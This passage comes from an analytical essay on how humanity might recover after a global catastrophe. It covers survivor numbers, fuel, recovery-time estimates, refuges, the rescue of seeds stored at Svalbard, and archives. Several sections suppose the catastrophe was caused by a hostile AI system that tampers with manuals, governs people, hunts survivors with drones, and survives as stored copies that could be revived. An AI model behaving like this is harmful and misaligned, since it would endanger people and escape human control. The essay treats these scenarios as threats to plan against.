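Henrich's critics dispute both the evidence and the model. Dwight Read argues that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends on how risky their environment is. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that neither archaeology nor the study of living peoples shows that population size drives complexity, and that people do not all copy the most skilled person. Tasmanians may also have given up fish because seals and shellfish fed them better, and they lived on the island for thousands of years before British colonists arrived. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific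 islands with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones.

Much of this dispute is about tools that most adults could learn to make, but survivors would be trying to keep skills that only specialists have, which can disappear suddenly. If a village's only pharmacist dies before training anyone, the village loses her skills.

Unlike the Tasmanians, survivors would also have books. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 80,000 of them in very dry countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. She thinks people could relearn germ theory, crop rotation and basic physics from books, though not the parts of medicine and science learned by practice. Having an example to copy is not always enough either, since Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without knowing how to make the concrete.

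If AI systems had replaced reference books before the catastrophe, survivors might have few recent books and no way to consult those systems. They would also have to treat digital manuals with suspicion, because a hostile system could have changed a drug dose or a wiring diagram. Textbooks printed twenty years earlier would be free of such tampering.

### How far away the neighbours are

In Case 3, Rodriguez calculates that bands of ten survivors, spread evenly over the world, would each have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another band, while groups of 100 would have to cross an area like the San Francisco Bay Area. If the world's 149 million square kilometres of land were divided equally, neighbouring bands would be about 43 km apart in a straight line, and neighbouring groups of 100 about 136 km apart.

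Survivors could walk these distances, but they wouldn't know which direction to go. The calculation also ignores oceans and mountains and assumes that people want to meet. But people would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, some would still have cars, and they could light beacon fires or build simple radios. Rodriguez thinks it extremely likely that some groups would grow well past the minimum viable population.

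She worries most that groups might avoid each other for fear of disease or violence. She doubts that thousands of groups would all do so for a generation, because the benefits of trade and specialised work would eventually outweigh the danger. Survivors could end their isolation sooner by agreeing on a few rules, such as a fixed market day, a quarantine hut and a promise not to seize travellers. For many of them, these rules would be the first shared government after the catastrophe.

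Scattered groups of survivors need less contact to stay genetically similar than to pass on skills. A common rule of thumb in conservation biology is that one migrant per generation is enough to stop separate groups from drifting far apart genetically. But an apprentice surgeon needs years with a teacher, and the teacher needs enough patients to stay in practice.

### Fuel, heat and scrap

Making steel, glass, cement and fertiliser takes intense heat, most of which comes from fossil fuels. Dartnell has asked whether a society could industrialise without them. His answer, in Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult", and he thinks the best chance may be to burn wood for heat and generate electricity from renewable sources. Mirrors can concentrate enough sunlight to run a generator but cannot easily reach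 the temperature of a blast furnace, according to an extract from his essay in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*.

Rodriguez is more hopeful, partly because plenty of coal is still near the surface. The North Antelope Rochelle open-cast mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. Charcoal burns hotter than coal, and forests regrow. Metals may be easier to get than they were for earlier societies, because people have already refined them and left them in cities and landfills.

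Britain in 1850 had canals and railways to move its coal, but a vast mine in Wyoming would be little use to survivors in Portugal, who would depend on nearby wood. A forest can supply a few forges for centuries, but it could not replace an industrial nation's coal.

Generating electricity on a small scale is much easier. During the Bosnian War, people built floating generators from car alternators and other scrap. Rodriguez mentions an old windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. Supporting the average European takes about 40,000 kilowatt hours of energy a year, so the windmill could have supported one person. It could also have run a clinic's refrigerator, lights and water pump many times over.

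A shortage of fuel therefore seems more likely to limit how rich survivors' descendants become than to keep them at subsistence. An AI catastrophe might leave fuel untouched, but a system that had spent years expanding its own industry could have emptied the best mines. It would also have left behind a huge amount of refined metal.

### Would industry come back, and when?

Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but industrialisation began once, in Britain. The researcher Karim Jebari argued in a 2019 talk that survivors would therefore probably regain farming but might never regain industry. China and Bengal had most of the conditions usually associated with industrialisation and did not industrialise, which suggested to him that Britain had been lucky.

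In *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, MichaelA (2020) replies to Jebari that industrialisation may have spread too fast for a second society to invent it independently. Farming spread slowly enough that other societies had thousands of years to invent it themselves, but factories reached other countries within decades, before anyone there had time to develop them. MichaelA accepts that this only weakens Jebari's argument and does not show that industry would return.

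A commenter, David Manheim, thinks earlier societies mainly lacked the knowledge that progress was possible, whereas survivors would know that people had once had aircraft and instant communication. Having broken engines and physics books to study should also make it easier to rebuild industry than it was to develop it the first time.

Rodriguez uses the first industrialisation to estimate how long a second might take. She supposes that survivors lose everything, including farming, but regain farming within years if the climate is suitable. If survivors had no help from the past, she would expect industry to follow after about 10,000 years, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did. She then adjusts for what survivors would inherit.

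| Inheritance | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Poorer natural resources, but leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times as fast |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Any reluctance to use technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All together | About 3 to 90 times |

This gives her 100 to 3,700 years as a best guess, and 1,000 to 33,000 years if Britain was very lucky.

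The estimate depends heavily on her expectation that institutions, norms and values would outlast the catastrophe, a view she calls very speculative. Excluding these factors changes her best guess to roughly 1,100 to 18,400 years. Cambodia's institutions recovered far more slowly than its schools and farms. If an AI system had governed for decades, survivors might not remember how to run a court, even if they still had plenty of books.

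Rodriguez turns these times into odds of recovery by assuming that stagnation ends in extinction only if a natural disaster gets there first. If the yearly risk is $m$ and recovery takes $T$ years, the chance of lasting that long is

$$(1 - m)^T$$

Assuming a yearly risk of one in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed, she puts the odds of recovery at 97% to 99.99%. At one in 14,000, close to a worst case for *Homo sapiens*, her range is 32% to 99%. The 32% looks too high, since this formula gives only about a 9% chance of lasting 33,000 years at that risk.

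She drafted the piece in 2019 and 2020. When she published it more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably substantially wrong. She had also become more worried about lasting stagnation, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

Florian Jehn, who reviews research on collapse, reaches a narrower range in Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024) by adding up how long each stage of development has typically taken. Going from foraging to settled farming took around 2,000 years in the Near East. Going from early farming to complex states took another 2,500 years, according to a study of 23 regional histories. The last step took about 500 years, judging by when Europeans began to leave farm work. His total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

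Survivors who kept farming would skip the first stage and need about 3,000 years. Jehn's figures come from societies that completed each stage under good conditions, so they are little help in estimating how many would fail. He thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely if the environment is still healthy, but is unsure whether industry would return. One of his readers argues that it could not, because only growing supplies of fossil fuel made industrial society possible.

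Jehn gives little weight to leftover knowledge, while Rodriguez relies on it. This difference explains much of the gap between his estimate of 5,000 years and her shortest estimates. His estimate is probably too long for survivors who still have tools, farms and people who can read. He notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by borrowing technology from countries that already had it. A few factories still working somewhere in the world could shorten recovery more than books would, however many survived.

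### A model of collapse and recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years. The technosphere is all of a civilisation's technology and what it produces. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, devised these futures to help astronomers look for alien technology and stress that the futures are not forecasts.

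In the model, a society starts with a stock of resources $R_0$ and uses up an amount $\delta$ each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for $r_d$ years and restarts with a fraction $r_f$ of its original stock. Leaving out random disasters, the share of time it is active after the first collapse is

$$\frac{r_f R_0/\delta}{r_f R_0/\delta + r_d}$$

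A future called "Living with the Land" starts with 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it first collapses after 240 years. Each restart provides 60 units, a tenth of the original stock, which lasts 24 years and is followed by 100 dormant years. It is active for 38% of the thousand years, the lowest share of the ten futures. Restarting with half the original stock would raise its active share after the first collapse from 19% to 55%. In most of the futures that collapse, the fraction recovered and the rate of depletion have the largest effects.

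Two futures with distributed government, "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden", cannot collapse because the model gives them no depletion and no disasters. Blanco and colleagues also assume that distributed governments can recover more of their resources, and they say these values are "not based on empirical observation". There may be good reasons to prefer distributed government, but the simulation does not test them. Its inputs can also be odd, as with "Living with the Land", which is supposed to be a low-impact society but has the highest depletion rate.

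The model cannot be used to estimate the chance of recovery either, because in it every collapsed society restarts after its dormant years. It contains no population, so no group is too small to recover. How much technology survives a collapse has almost no effect on the results, because nothing else in the equations depends on it.

### If the system is still at large

A hostile AI system that was still active would undermine Rodriguez's main argument. She doubts that human enemies could kill every scattered group after a collapse, because they would lack the transport to find and attack each one. A system with working drones might not have that problem. One commenter on her post thinks extinction would become a serious danger in a future war with billions of robotic drones hunting survivors, including people in bunkers. In the formula for extinction, such a system raises $c$, which spreading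 out cannot reduce.

It would also make contact dangerous. Radio signals, beacon fires, headlights and smoke from a forge would help the system find survivors as well as helping them find one another. The system could watch the rivers, roads and cities where people are most likely to meet, or broadcast an invitation in a human voice. Survivors could send letters by messengers on foot, which would be enough to arrange marriages and apprenticeships but much too slow for running a railway.

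Groups in hiding could probably keep farming and might keep some medicine. They could not rebuild industry, because furnaces and power stations are easy to see. Their population could recover while technology stood still, and the leftover fuel would spoil in the meantime.

A small yearly risk adds up over the periods in these estimates. If the system had a one in 1,000 chance each year of returning and killing everyone, survivors would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. The risk would fall over time if the system could not replace its worn-out parts, but it might not fall at all if the system had its own mines and chip factories.

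Survivors would therefore need to decide how long to hide, probably without knowing which kind of system they faced. They could start with work that is hard to see, such as copying manuals and training apprentices, and light a forge far from any village before they lit one at home. The longer they waited, the more skills they would lose, even if nothing attacked. An engineer who is 45 when the system falls silent can still train a successor after seven years in hiding, but probably not after forty.

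## Help from outside: surviving islands, refuges and stored supplies

A village that loses its last engineer could recover much faster if another place still had engineers and could send one. Seed, spare parts and teachers might come from a region that the catastrophe spared or from a refuge, and seed and parts might also come from stores that people filled beforehand. Each source fails in different circumstances, and an AI system that reached every country could disable some of them more easily than a war could.

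### Islands that might escape

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two health researchers in New Zealand, have ranked island states as places from which humanity could start again. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), they scored 20 states on their location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. In a follow-up paper, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, they note that islands did relatively well against COVID-19, which is some evidence that islands could serve as refuges.

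In 2022 Boyd and Wilson applied a stricter test to islands' prospects in a nuclear winter. They first asked which islands could still grow enough food for their own people in a severe case, then compared those islands' energy, manufacturing, health systems and stability. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu might keep a population alive, but they have little industry, so they could do less than the other three to restore technology elsewhere.

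Wilson, Boyd and Marnie Prickett estimated in 2023 that New Zealand's main food exports contain 3.9 times the energy its people eat. In their worst case, a 61% fall in production, the exports would still contain about 1.5 times what people eat. But New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel, along with many of the parts that keep its power stations, tractors and water systems working. Boyd and Wilson warn that failures in these systems could lead to a rapid breakdown even with food in the fields.

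A later study by Boyd, Wilson and others estimated how little fuel New Zealand could manage with. Its stored diesel would last weeks in ordinary use and months under strict rationing. Growing enough wheat to feed everyone would take as little as 5.4 million litres of diesel a year, compared with 12.3 million for potatoes and 38.7 million for dairy products. Farmers could make enough fuel for the wheat from canola grown on only a few per cent of the land now under grain. A small refinery for farm fuel, built in advance, could therefore determine whether the country stays industrial. In 2023 Boyd said he knew of no national plan for this kind of catastrophe, or even of a list of priorities for rationing.

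New Zealand's food exports could feed only about 20 million people in a normal year and perhaps 8 million in the worst case, before subtracting what New Zealanders would need themselves. The country would do more good by sending breeding animals, seed and people who could teach than by sending food, provided it had fuel for the ships.

### What happens to the food trade

Most countries would probably lose much of the food they now import. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models trade in wheat, maize, rice and soya beans after two shocks. In one, smoke from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan dims the sun, and most countries lose 50% to 100% of their food imports. In the other, industry and electricity fail worldwide, and most lose 25% to 50%. The second shock disrupts trade less because it lowers yields fairly evenly, whereas the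 cold caused by the first lowers them most in the main exporting countries.

The second shock more closely resembles an attack by an AI system, and Jehn and colleagues name globally coordinated cyberattacks as a possible cause. However, their model is deliberately simple. In it, if a country's yields fall by 30%, its exports also fall by 30%, while ships still sail, buyers still pay, and no government bans exports.

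A government that fed its own people first would cut exports much more. If a country normally grows $P$ tonnes, eats $C$ tonnes and loses a share $y$ of its harvest, what it has left to sell is

$$X = P(1 - y) - C$$

A country that grows 10 million tonnes of grain and consumes 6 million normally exports 4 million. If it loses a quarter of its harvest, it has 1.5 million tonnes to sell, a fall of more than 60%. If it loses 40%, it has nothing to sell. The estimates for the second shock are therefore probably too optimistic for importers, unless people in exporting countries eat less or feed less grain to animals.

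The world has little recent experience of a shock on this scale. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026), in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, found that a typical country's worst year since 1961 cut its crops by about 30%, but worldwide falls of more than 5% were rare. When one country's harvest failed, another nearly always had food to sell. In *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, Jehn wants governments to agree on trade rules for such an emergency before it happens. This seems wise, because a country that has just lost a quarter of its harvest will be unwilling to negotiate.

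### Food that needs no harvest

In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued that people could survive several years without normal harvests. They proposed growing mushrooms on wood, making sugar from plant fibre, growing edible bacteria on natural gas, and moving hardy crops to wherever they would still grow. Researchers now call these *resilient foods*. Denkenberger later co-founded ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies them.

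Resilient foods would change the race between stocks and production that Winter described. Survivors with ten months of food could not last a year without any harvest. But if resilient foods appeared after three months and production then grew steadily to meet everyone's needs after another twelve, survivors would use nine months of stores, three while they waited and six while production grew.

*Food Without Agriculture* (García Martínez, Behr and Denkenberger, 2024) reviews ways of making food from carbon dioxide, gas or wood, and concludes that fermentation and chemical synthesis could provide all the main nutrients. In 2024, the Finnish company Solar Foods opened a factory that grows protein-rich bacteria on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. It can make about 160 tonnes of powder a year, enough protein for roughly 6,000 people. A 2024 simulation by Jehn and others found that seaweed farms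 in tropical seas could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months of a nuclear war, though part of that would be animal feed and fuel.

Nobody has shown that such foods could grow from niche products to staples during a disaster. ALLFED's *Food Without Agriculture* still lists pilot plants and regulatory approval among the next steps. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) includes AI among the possible causes of a worldwide food shock. That cause would affect the choice of food, because a bacterial protein plant needs steady electricity, pure gases and computer controls, all of which a shutdown would remove. Mushrooms grown on logs and seaweed grown on ropes need hardly any of this, so they would suit survivors who were still afraid to turn the power on.

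### Hanson's refuge for a hundred people

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson proposes preparing small refuges for disasters that kill nearly everyone. He assumes that humanity survives if 100 people remain close together, the bottom of Rodriguez's range for a minimum viable population. He cites evidence that about 70 people founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. In his scenario, survivors would start as hunter-gatherers and return to something like today's population and output within 20,000 years.

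The case for a refuge depends on whether a disaster could leave survivors in numbers close to that threshold. Hanson notes that for wars, plagues and some other disasters, each doubling in severity makes an event only modestly rarer. He considers two ways of extending this pattern to the largest events. In the first, a disaster kills as many people as its severity implies, up to the whole population. The yearly chance of extinction would then be about one in a thousand, but almost no disaster would stop near 100 survivors, so a refuge would hardly ever matter.

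In the second, people differ greatly in how well they resist, because some live far away or have more stores. If $S$ is the severity of the disaster, $T$ the world's population and $D$ the number who die, then

$$\frac{1}{D} = \frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{T}$$

A disaster with a severity equal to the whole population kills half of it, one nine times as severe kills 90%, and one 99 times as severe kills 99%. In this version of the model, the last few people are very hard to kill, so the yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone falls below one in three million, while the chance of one that leaves fewer than 100 people is one in 500,000. Halving the number of survivors needed would make extinction about 25% less likely.

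Hanson also claims that cutting the number of survivors needed from 1,000 to ten, perhaps with a sperm bank, would be like making such disasters 50 times rarer. That looks like a mistake, because if each halving of the number removes a quarter of the risk, a hundredfold cut makes extinction only six or seven times rarer.

The second version assumes nobody goes looking for the last survivors. An AI system that wanted everyone dead might hunt down people in remote places or with large stores. The first version is closer to the truth for such a system, and refuges have almost no role in it.

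Hanson imagines secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies and ways to watch the surface and keep others out. He would fill them with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a hundred people could not maintain machines and would get little practical use from most books. The occupants would rotate in and out to keep their skills fresh. He also suggests a cheap test of the idea, which is to leave volunteers near a trial refuge for long periods and see whether they could return to a simple way of life.

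Hanson quotes two critics, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury, who accuse him of wanting to preserve Western power structures. He regards the charge as bizarre, and a plan to restart humanity with hunter-gatherers is poorly suited to preserving them. But there is still a fair question about who controls a refuge, because whoever builds it decides who enters, who waits and when the door opens. The hunter-gatherers in Hanson's plan might reasonably want a say in those decisions.

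### When a refuge would decide the outcome

The philosopher Nick Beckstead doubts that a refuge would make an important difference in many catastrophes. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe* (Beckstead, 2015) sets out three conditions for a refuge to be useful. A global catastrophe must happen, people in the refuge must survive it, and they must then be able to help civilisation recover when people outside could not. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Even a refuge certain to survive is a poor investment if others would have recovered without it in 99 cases out of 100.

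Many accidental refuges already exist. Beckstead lists more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, as well as submarines that can keep crews of over 100 underwater for 90 days. Swiss bunkers have room for the country's whole population and hold four and a half months of food.

He classes "runaway AI" as "overkill", alongside alien invasion, because a powerful enemy could easily destroy any survivors. This doesn't hold for every AI catastrophe, since some would end with the system broken or beaten. The table's right-hand column shows where these outcomes fit in his scheme.

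| Kind of catastrophe | Beckstead's view of a refuge | Comparable AI outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Overkill | The people inside die too | The system still rules and hunts survivors |
| Very long environmental damage | It does not solve the problem | The system ruined the climate before it failed |
| A short period of intense destruction | It could hold the only survivors, but hardly any known threat would leave things that way | The system releases an engineered disease and then breaks down |
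| Global food crisis | It might help if it is secret and well stocked | A long shutdown stops farming worldwide |
| Social collapse | It might help people coordinate | The system breaks down and essential services stop |
| Underkill | People outside recover without it | People stop the attempt early |

Beckstead thinks the best remaining argument for refuges is coordination. After a social collapse, a refuge would hold a tiny share of the world's food, tools and skilled people, but it might be the only place that had all three and a group already able to work together. Five hundred people with a doctor, seed, a workshop and agreed rules could help a district more than 5,000 strangers with the same goods among them. Even so, he suspects governments would do more good by spending the money on general skills and food supplies, or on testing how quickly people could expand food production.

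Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) are more hopeful in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, from the same journal issue. They argue that the best refuge would be *surface-independent*, meaning its people could live without any contact with the Earth's surface. It would protect them from poisoned air, failed harvests and desperate survivors outside. Its builders would have to solve the related problems of food and heat.

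A person's food supplies roughly 100 watts of energy, averaged over the day. If a refuge turns a share $\eta$ of its electricity into food energy, each person needs

$$\frac{100\ \text{watts}}{\eta}$$

of electrical power for food alone. If lamps and crops manage 1%, that is 10 kilowatts each, or a megawatt for 100 people, and nearly all of it ends up as heat in a sealed cave. A process that managed 10% would need a tenth as much power. Baum and colleagues therefore favour chemical food synthesis, and would remove heat through pipes, running groundwater or ice. García Martínez, Alvarado and colleagues (2021), in *Chemical Synthesis of Food from CO₂ for Space Missions and Food Resilience*, found that for long missions a synthesis plant would be a more efficient choice than packed meals or algae grown under lamps.

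Baum and colleagues also consider refuges in space, which could be made cheaper by adding them to missions already funded by governments or companies. An island refuge would be far cheaper. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, by Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green, examines existing islands as shelters. Many remote islands already have research stations with housing and generators.

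A sealed refuge protects against the food and environmental dangers that Beckstead lists, but not against an active enemy. The enemy could easily spot a megawatt of waste heat from the air unless groundwater carried the heat far away.

### Seeds from Svalbard

Supplies stored against catastrophe have had one real test. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept a collection of 141,052 seed *accessions*, or separately catalogued samples, at Tel Hadia, about 33 kilometres south of Aleppo, Syria. The collection included old varieties and wild relatives of wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas. In 2008 ICARDA began sending duplicates to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a store inside a frozen mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island.

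War began in Syria in 2011, and most of ICARDA's staff left in 2012. A few Syrians stayed and shipped another 14,363 samples to Svalbard by 2014, when the last of them had to leave. By then the vault held 116,476 of ICARDA's samples, and Turkey had taken almost 14,000 more that had no other duplicate. Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* (2020) reports that the war destroyed 1,657 accessions, just over 1% of the collection.

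ICARDA then moved its seed work to Lebanon and Morocco and took its samples back in three batches. The table gives the figures from ICARDA (2019).

| Year | Samples to Lebanon | Samples to Morocco | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,781 | 29,290 | 38,071 |
| 2017 | 19,891 | 34,465 | 54,356 |
| 2019 | 7,615 | 16,434 | 24,049 |
| All | 36,287 | 80,189 | 116,476 |

Regrowing the seeds took longer than moving them. According to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017), staff sowed the first batch in November 2015, harvested new seed in 2016 and had returned more than 20,000 fresh samples to the vault by September 2017. Since 2016 they have regrown more than 30,000 samples a year, and by September 2020 they had returned 81,007 samples to Svalbard.

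Botany One's *Syrian seed rescue a triumph of international cooperation* (2020) estimates that the whole rescue will take until 2030 or longer. Cultivated cereals are easy to regrow, but wild and cross-pollinating plants need individual care. In Lebanon, ICARDA uses 240 cages to stop insects from carrying pollen between samples.

Shipping the seeds cost little; Crop Trust (2017) put its total contribution to the transport at just over $75,000. The work after they arrived cost more. ICARDA had trained staff, two host countries at peace, working airlines and donors who would pay for more than a decade of regrowing. After a worldwide catastrophe, survivors might have the same seeds but lack all of these.

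A seed vault also holds far too little to feed anyone directly. A typical Svalbard sample contains about 500 seeds. Sowing one hectare of wheat takes around 3.5 million, so survivors would have to multiply the seed first. If each seed yields 30, then after $t$ seasons one sample has become

$$500 \times 30^t$$

seeds. Three seasons give enough to sow about four hectares, and five give enough for about 3,500 hectares, which might feed 28,000 people. That assumes six good harvests, with nobody eating any of the first five. Survivors would do much better to guard the ordinary grain in the nearest barn. They would need the vault later, to breed crops that could withstand a new disease or a changed climate.

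Ownership rules could also keep survivors from using stored seeds. News Ghana's *Arctic Seed Vault Hits 1.3 Million Samples in Historic 2026 Deposit* (2026) notes that the seeds remain the property of whoever deposited them, and that the vault cannot hand them out. Governments trust the vault because of this rule, and it worked for ICARDA because ICARDA still existed. A vault's owners could add a second rule naming who may open the boxes if the institution that deposited them no longer exists.

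Other countries have learned from Syria, though slowly. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault* reports that Ukraine sent 773 samples in 2026, its first deposit since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Svalbard now holds about a tenth of Ukraine's collection of more than 154,000 samples. Ukraine has moved another 51,000 to a backup centre in the west of the country.

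### Archives of knowledge

Several groups have tried to store knowledge the same way. In 2020 the software company GitHub put 21 terabytes of public computer code on reels of film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. In Austria, the Memory of Mankind project prints text on ceramic tablets and keeps them in a salt mine. The Arch Mission Foundation engraved 30 million pages, including much of Wikipedia, on thin nickel discs and sent them to the Moon in 2019 aboard an Israeli lander. The lander crashed, and nobody knows what condition the discs are in.

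In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger argued for storing data on the Moon so that a future civilisation could find it, even one that arose after human extinction. The Moon has no weather or looters, and a controlling system that had lost its rockets could not alter the data there. But survivors could not retrieve the data until they had recovered the technology to reach the Moon, so it would not help them relearn basic skills such as making soap. A lunar archive may still be a good way to leave a message for distant successors.

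Survivors need archives that they can reach on foot and read without equipment. A shelf of practical books in each of a thousand villages would be much more useful than a million books in one mine, and much harder to destroy. Hanson's doubts about books apply to a band of 100 foragers, who have no use for a chapter on steelmaking, but much less to 50,000 people with scrap metal and a river.

After an AI catastrophe, engineers who distrusted every computer they found could use GitHub's film to rebuild software. It contains programs copied in February 2020, before any of today's most capable AI systems existed, so none of those systems could have altered them.

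### The case against depending on outsiders

Donors have their own interests. The aid Cambodians could get, for example, depended on other governments' quarrel with Vietnam. The conditions attached to the Marshall Plan did more good, but West Germany did not choose them freely either. Cheap imported food can also ruin the farmers a recovering country most needs. In 2010 Bill Clinton said he regretted trade policies that had helped American rice growers but taken away Haiti's capacity to grow its own rice.

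Aid can also stop for reasons unrelated to the people receiving it. In early 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and within two months the secretary of state announced he had cancelled 83% of the aid agency's programmes. Clinics in many countries ran out of medicines they had expected to keep receiving for years.

The danger depends on how much of its needs a community gets from outside. Suppose outsiders supply a share $a$ of a town's food, and the town has stores equal to $S$ months of everything it eats. If the aid stops, the stores can fill the gap for

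$$\frac{S}{a}$$

months. With six months of stores, a town that gets a quarter of its food from outside has two years to adjust. One that gets three-quarters has eight months, which may not include a harvest.

Finally, outsiders may rule, even without sending troops. In 2022 Russian soldiers stole farm machinery from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, and the dealer locked the machines remotely. Most people were pleased, but a donor could also lock the machines it had supplied to a district that voted against the donor's wishes.

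The main reply is that small groups rarely rebuild alone, because they cannot support enough specialists. Henderson Island in the South Pacific is a harsher example than Tasmania. Its few dozen Polynesian settlers imported volcanic stone and pearl shell from islands hundreds of kilometres away. The archaeologist Marshall Weisler found that the imports stopped around 1450. The settlers managed for a time with clamshell tools, but the island was empty when a Spanish ship arrived in 1606.

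Henderson Island's history supports both sides of the argument. The settlers could not live there for long without trade, but because they relied on it, they were lost when it ended. They had little choice, since the island has no good stone. Survivors on better land have more choice. Starving people need flour first, but survivors who have enough to eat could prefer help that reduces what they will need next year, such as a bull, a bag of seed or a visiting surgeon who trains two others.

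Hanson also warns that outsiders cannot supply cooperation. Where people cooperate badly, a place can stay poor even after foreigners send huge resources and training, though good cooperation can bring quick recovery from a devastating war. If a controlling system has spent years teaching neighbours to fear one another, sending them equipment will not restore their trust. A donor could still help by giving aid that neighbours have to manage together, such as one pump for three villages.

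### If the system reached every region

Distance protects an island from smoke and infected travellers, but not from software. New Zealand's banks, power stations and milking sheds run on much the same systems as everyone else's, and data reaches the country through a few undersea cables. Its government could cut those cables if it understood the danger in time and accepted the disruption. People elsewhere would also need to ask why an island had survived. It might have been lucky or well prepared, or the controlling system might have spared it because people there were still working for that system.

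A refuge would be hard to hide from a system that could read records. Somebody would have to buy the land, order the concrete, pay the builders and deliver ten years of food, and each step would probably leave a trace in a database. Remote farming valleys and other places that nobody thought of as refuges would leave fewer traces. Paper books, hand tools and ordinary seed would be most likely to survive, because they contain no software, they exist in millions of places, and a system would gain little by destroying them.

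Equipment from outside could bring the system back, but some items are much riskier than others. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. The small computer that controls a water pump has far too little memory for that, but it could hold a short program that connects to a copy elsewhere. A donated server could hold the whole model, and so could a memory card the size of a fingernail. Running the model would take far more powerful hardware than storing it, but a stored copy could still be run once somebody had built that hardware.

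Survivors could therefore accept hand pumps and ploughs without inspection, replace the controls on larger machines with switches and valves, and keep general-purpose computers off any network until someone they trusted had checked them. People in the spared region would have the same worry about devices from the stricken area. They might refuse to let refugees bring in telephones, or close their ports to the area entirely, which would harm survivors who needed insulin.

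Survivors could come to depend on the donor for inspections if only the donor's engineers can certify a machine as clean. Survivors who still have a few engineers should send them to learn the checks before sending them to collect the machines.

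## Should survivors rebuild, and what?

Survivors who have food, seed and a few engineers still face three choices, which are easy to confuse. They must decide whether to have children and continue as a population, whether to restore industrial society with its power stations, factories and hospitals, and whether to restore the kind of technology that ruled them. The answers can differ, since a community could want children and antibiotics and still refuse to build another advanced AI system.

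Rebuilding seems obviously right if life was better before the collapse than after it. Some scholars doubt that life was better before many past collapses.

### Health and comfort after the fall of Rome

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, calls a society built on domination a "Goliath". His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) argues that many people lived better after such societies fell. According to a review in The Tyee (2025), he writes that people ate better and grew taller after the fall of the Western Roman Empire, and that some collapses were almost tranquil.

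The political scientist James C. Scott had made a similar argument about much older states in *Against the Grain* (2017). No Tech Magazine's *Praising Collapse* (2023) reprints a passage in which he asks why anyone should deplore a collapse that breaks up a "typically oppressive state" into smaller pieces. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) summarises some of his evidence from bones that people who lived on grain were smaller and less well nourished than hunter-gatherers, and that the women were more often anaemic. *Some links to James C Scott* (gaddeswarup, 2017) quotes lines in which Scott only wondered whether leaving the early states might often have been good for people's health and safety. Those people could go back to foraging, which could feed only a small fraction of today's population.

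In *The rewards of ruin*, Kemp gives several reasons why a collapse could improve health. States often took taxes in grain, so when tax collection stopped, people had more to eat and could raise animals instead of tax crops. Leaving crowded cities reduced infection. If many people had died, the remaining workers could bargain for better wages. Kemp also says that Romans were 8 cm shorter than they might have been, but this figure compares them with a projection of earlier growth and does not mean that they shrank by 8 cm.

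The largest study of Roman skeletons, *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*, partly supports him. Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019) collected measurements of more than 10,000 adults born between 500 BC and AD 750. Few skeletons are complete, so they combined the lengths of four arm and leg bones into a single score for how well people had grown. The score declined during the last two centuries BC and was lowest in the late first century AD, close to the height of Roman power. It then rose, slowly at first and much faster from the fifth century, when the western empire fell.

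Two details fit Kemp's account less well. The improvement began about three centuries before the fall, so the fall cannot have started it. Diets also improved as people became shorter. At the empire's peak, Romans ate more meat and a wider range of fruit and vegetables than people before or after them, so taxes that took their food are unlikely to be the main reason they were short. Jongman and colleagues favour disease as the explanation, because large cities and busy trade routes spread infections.

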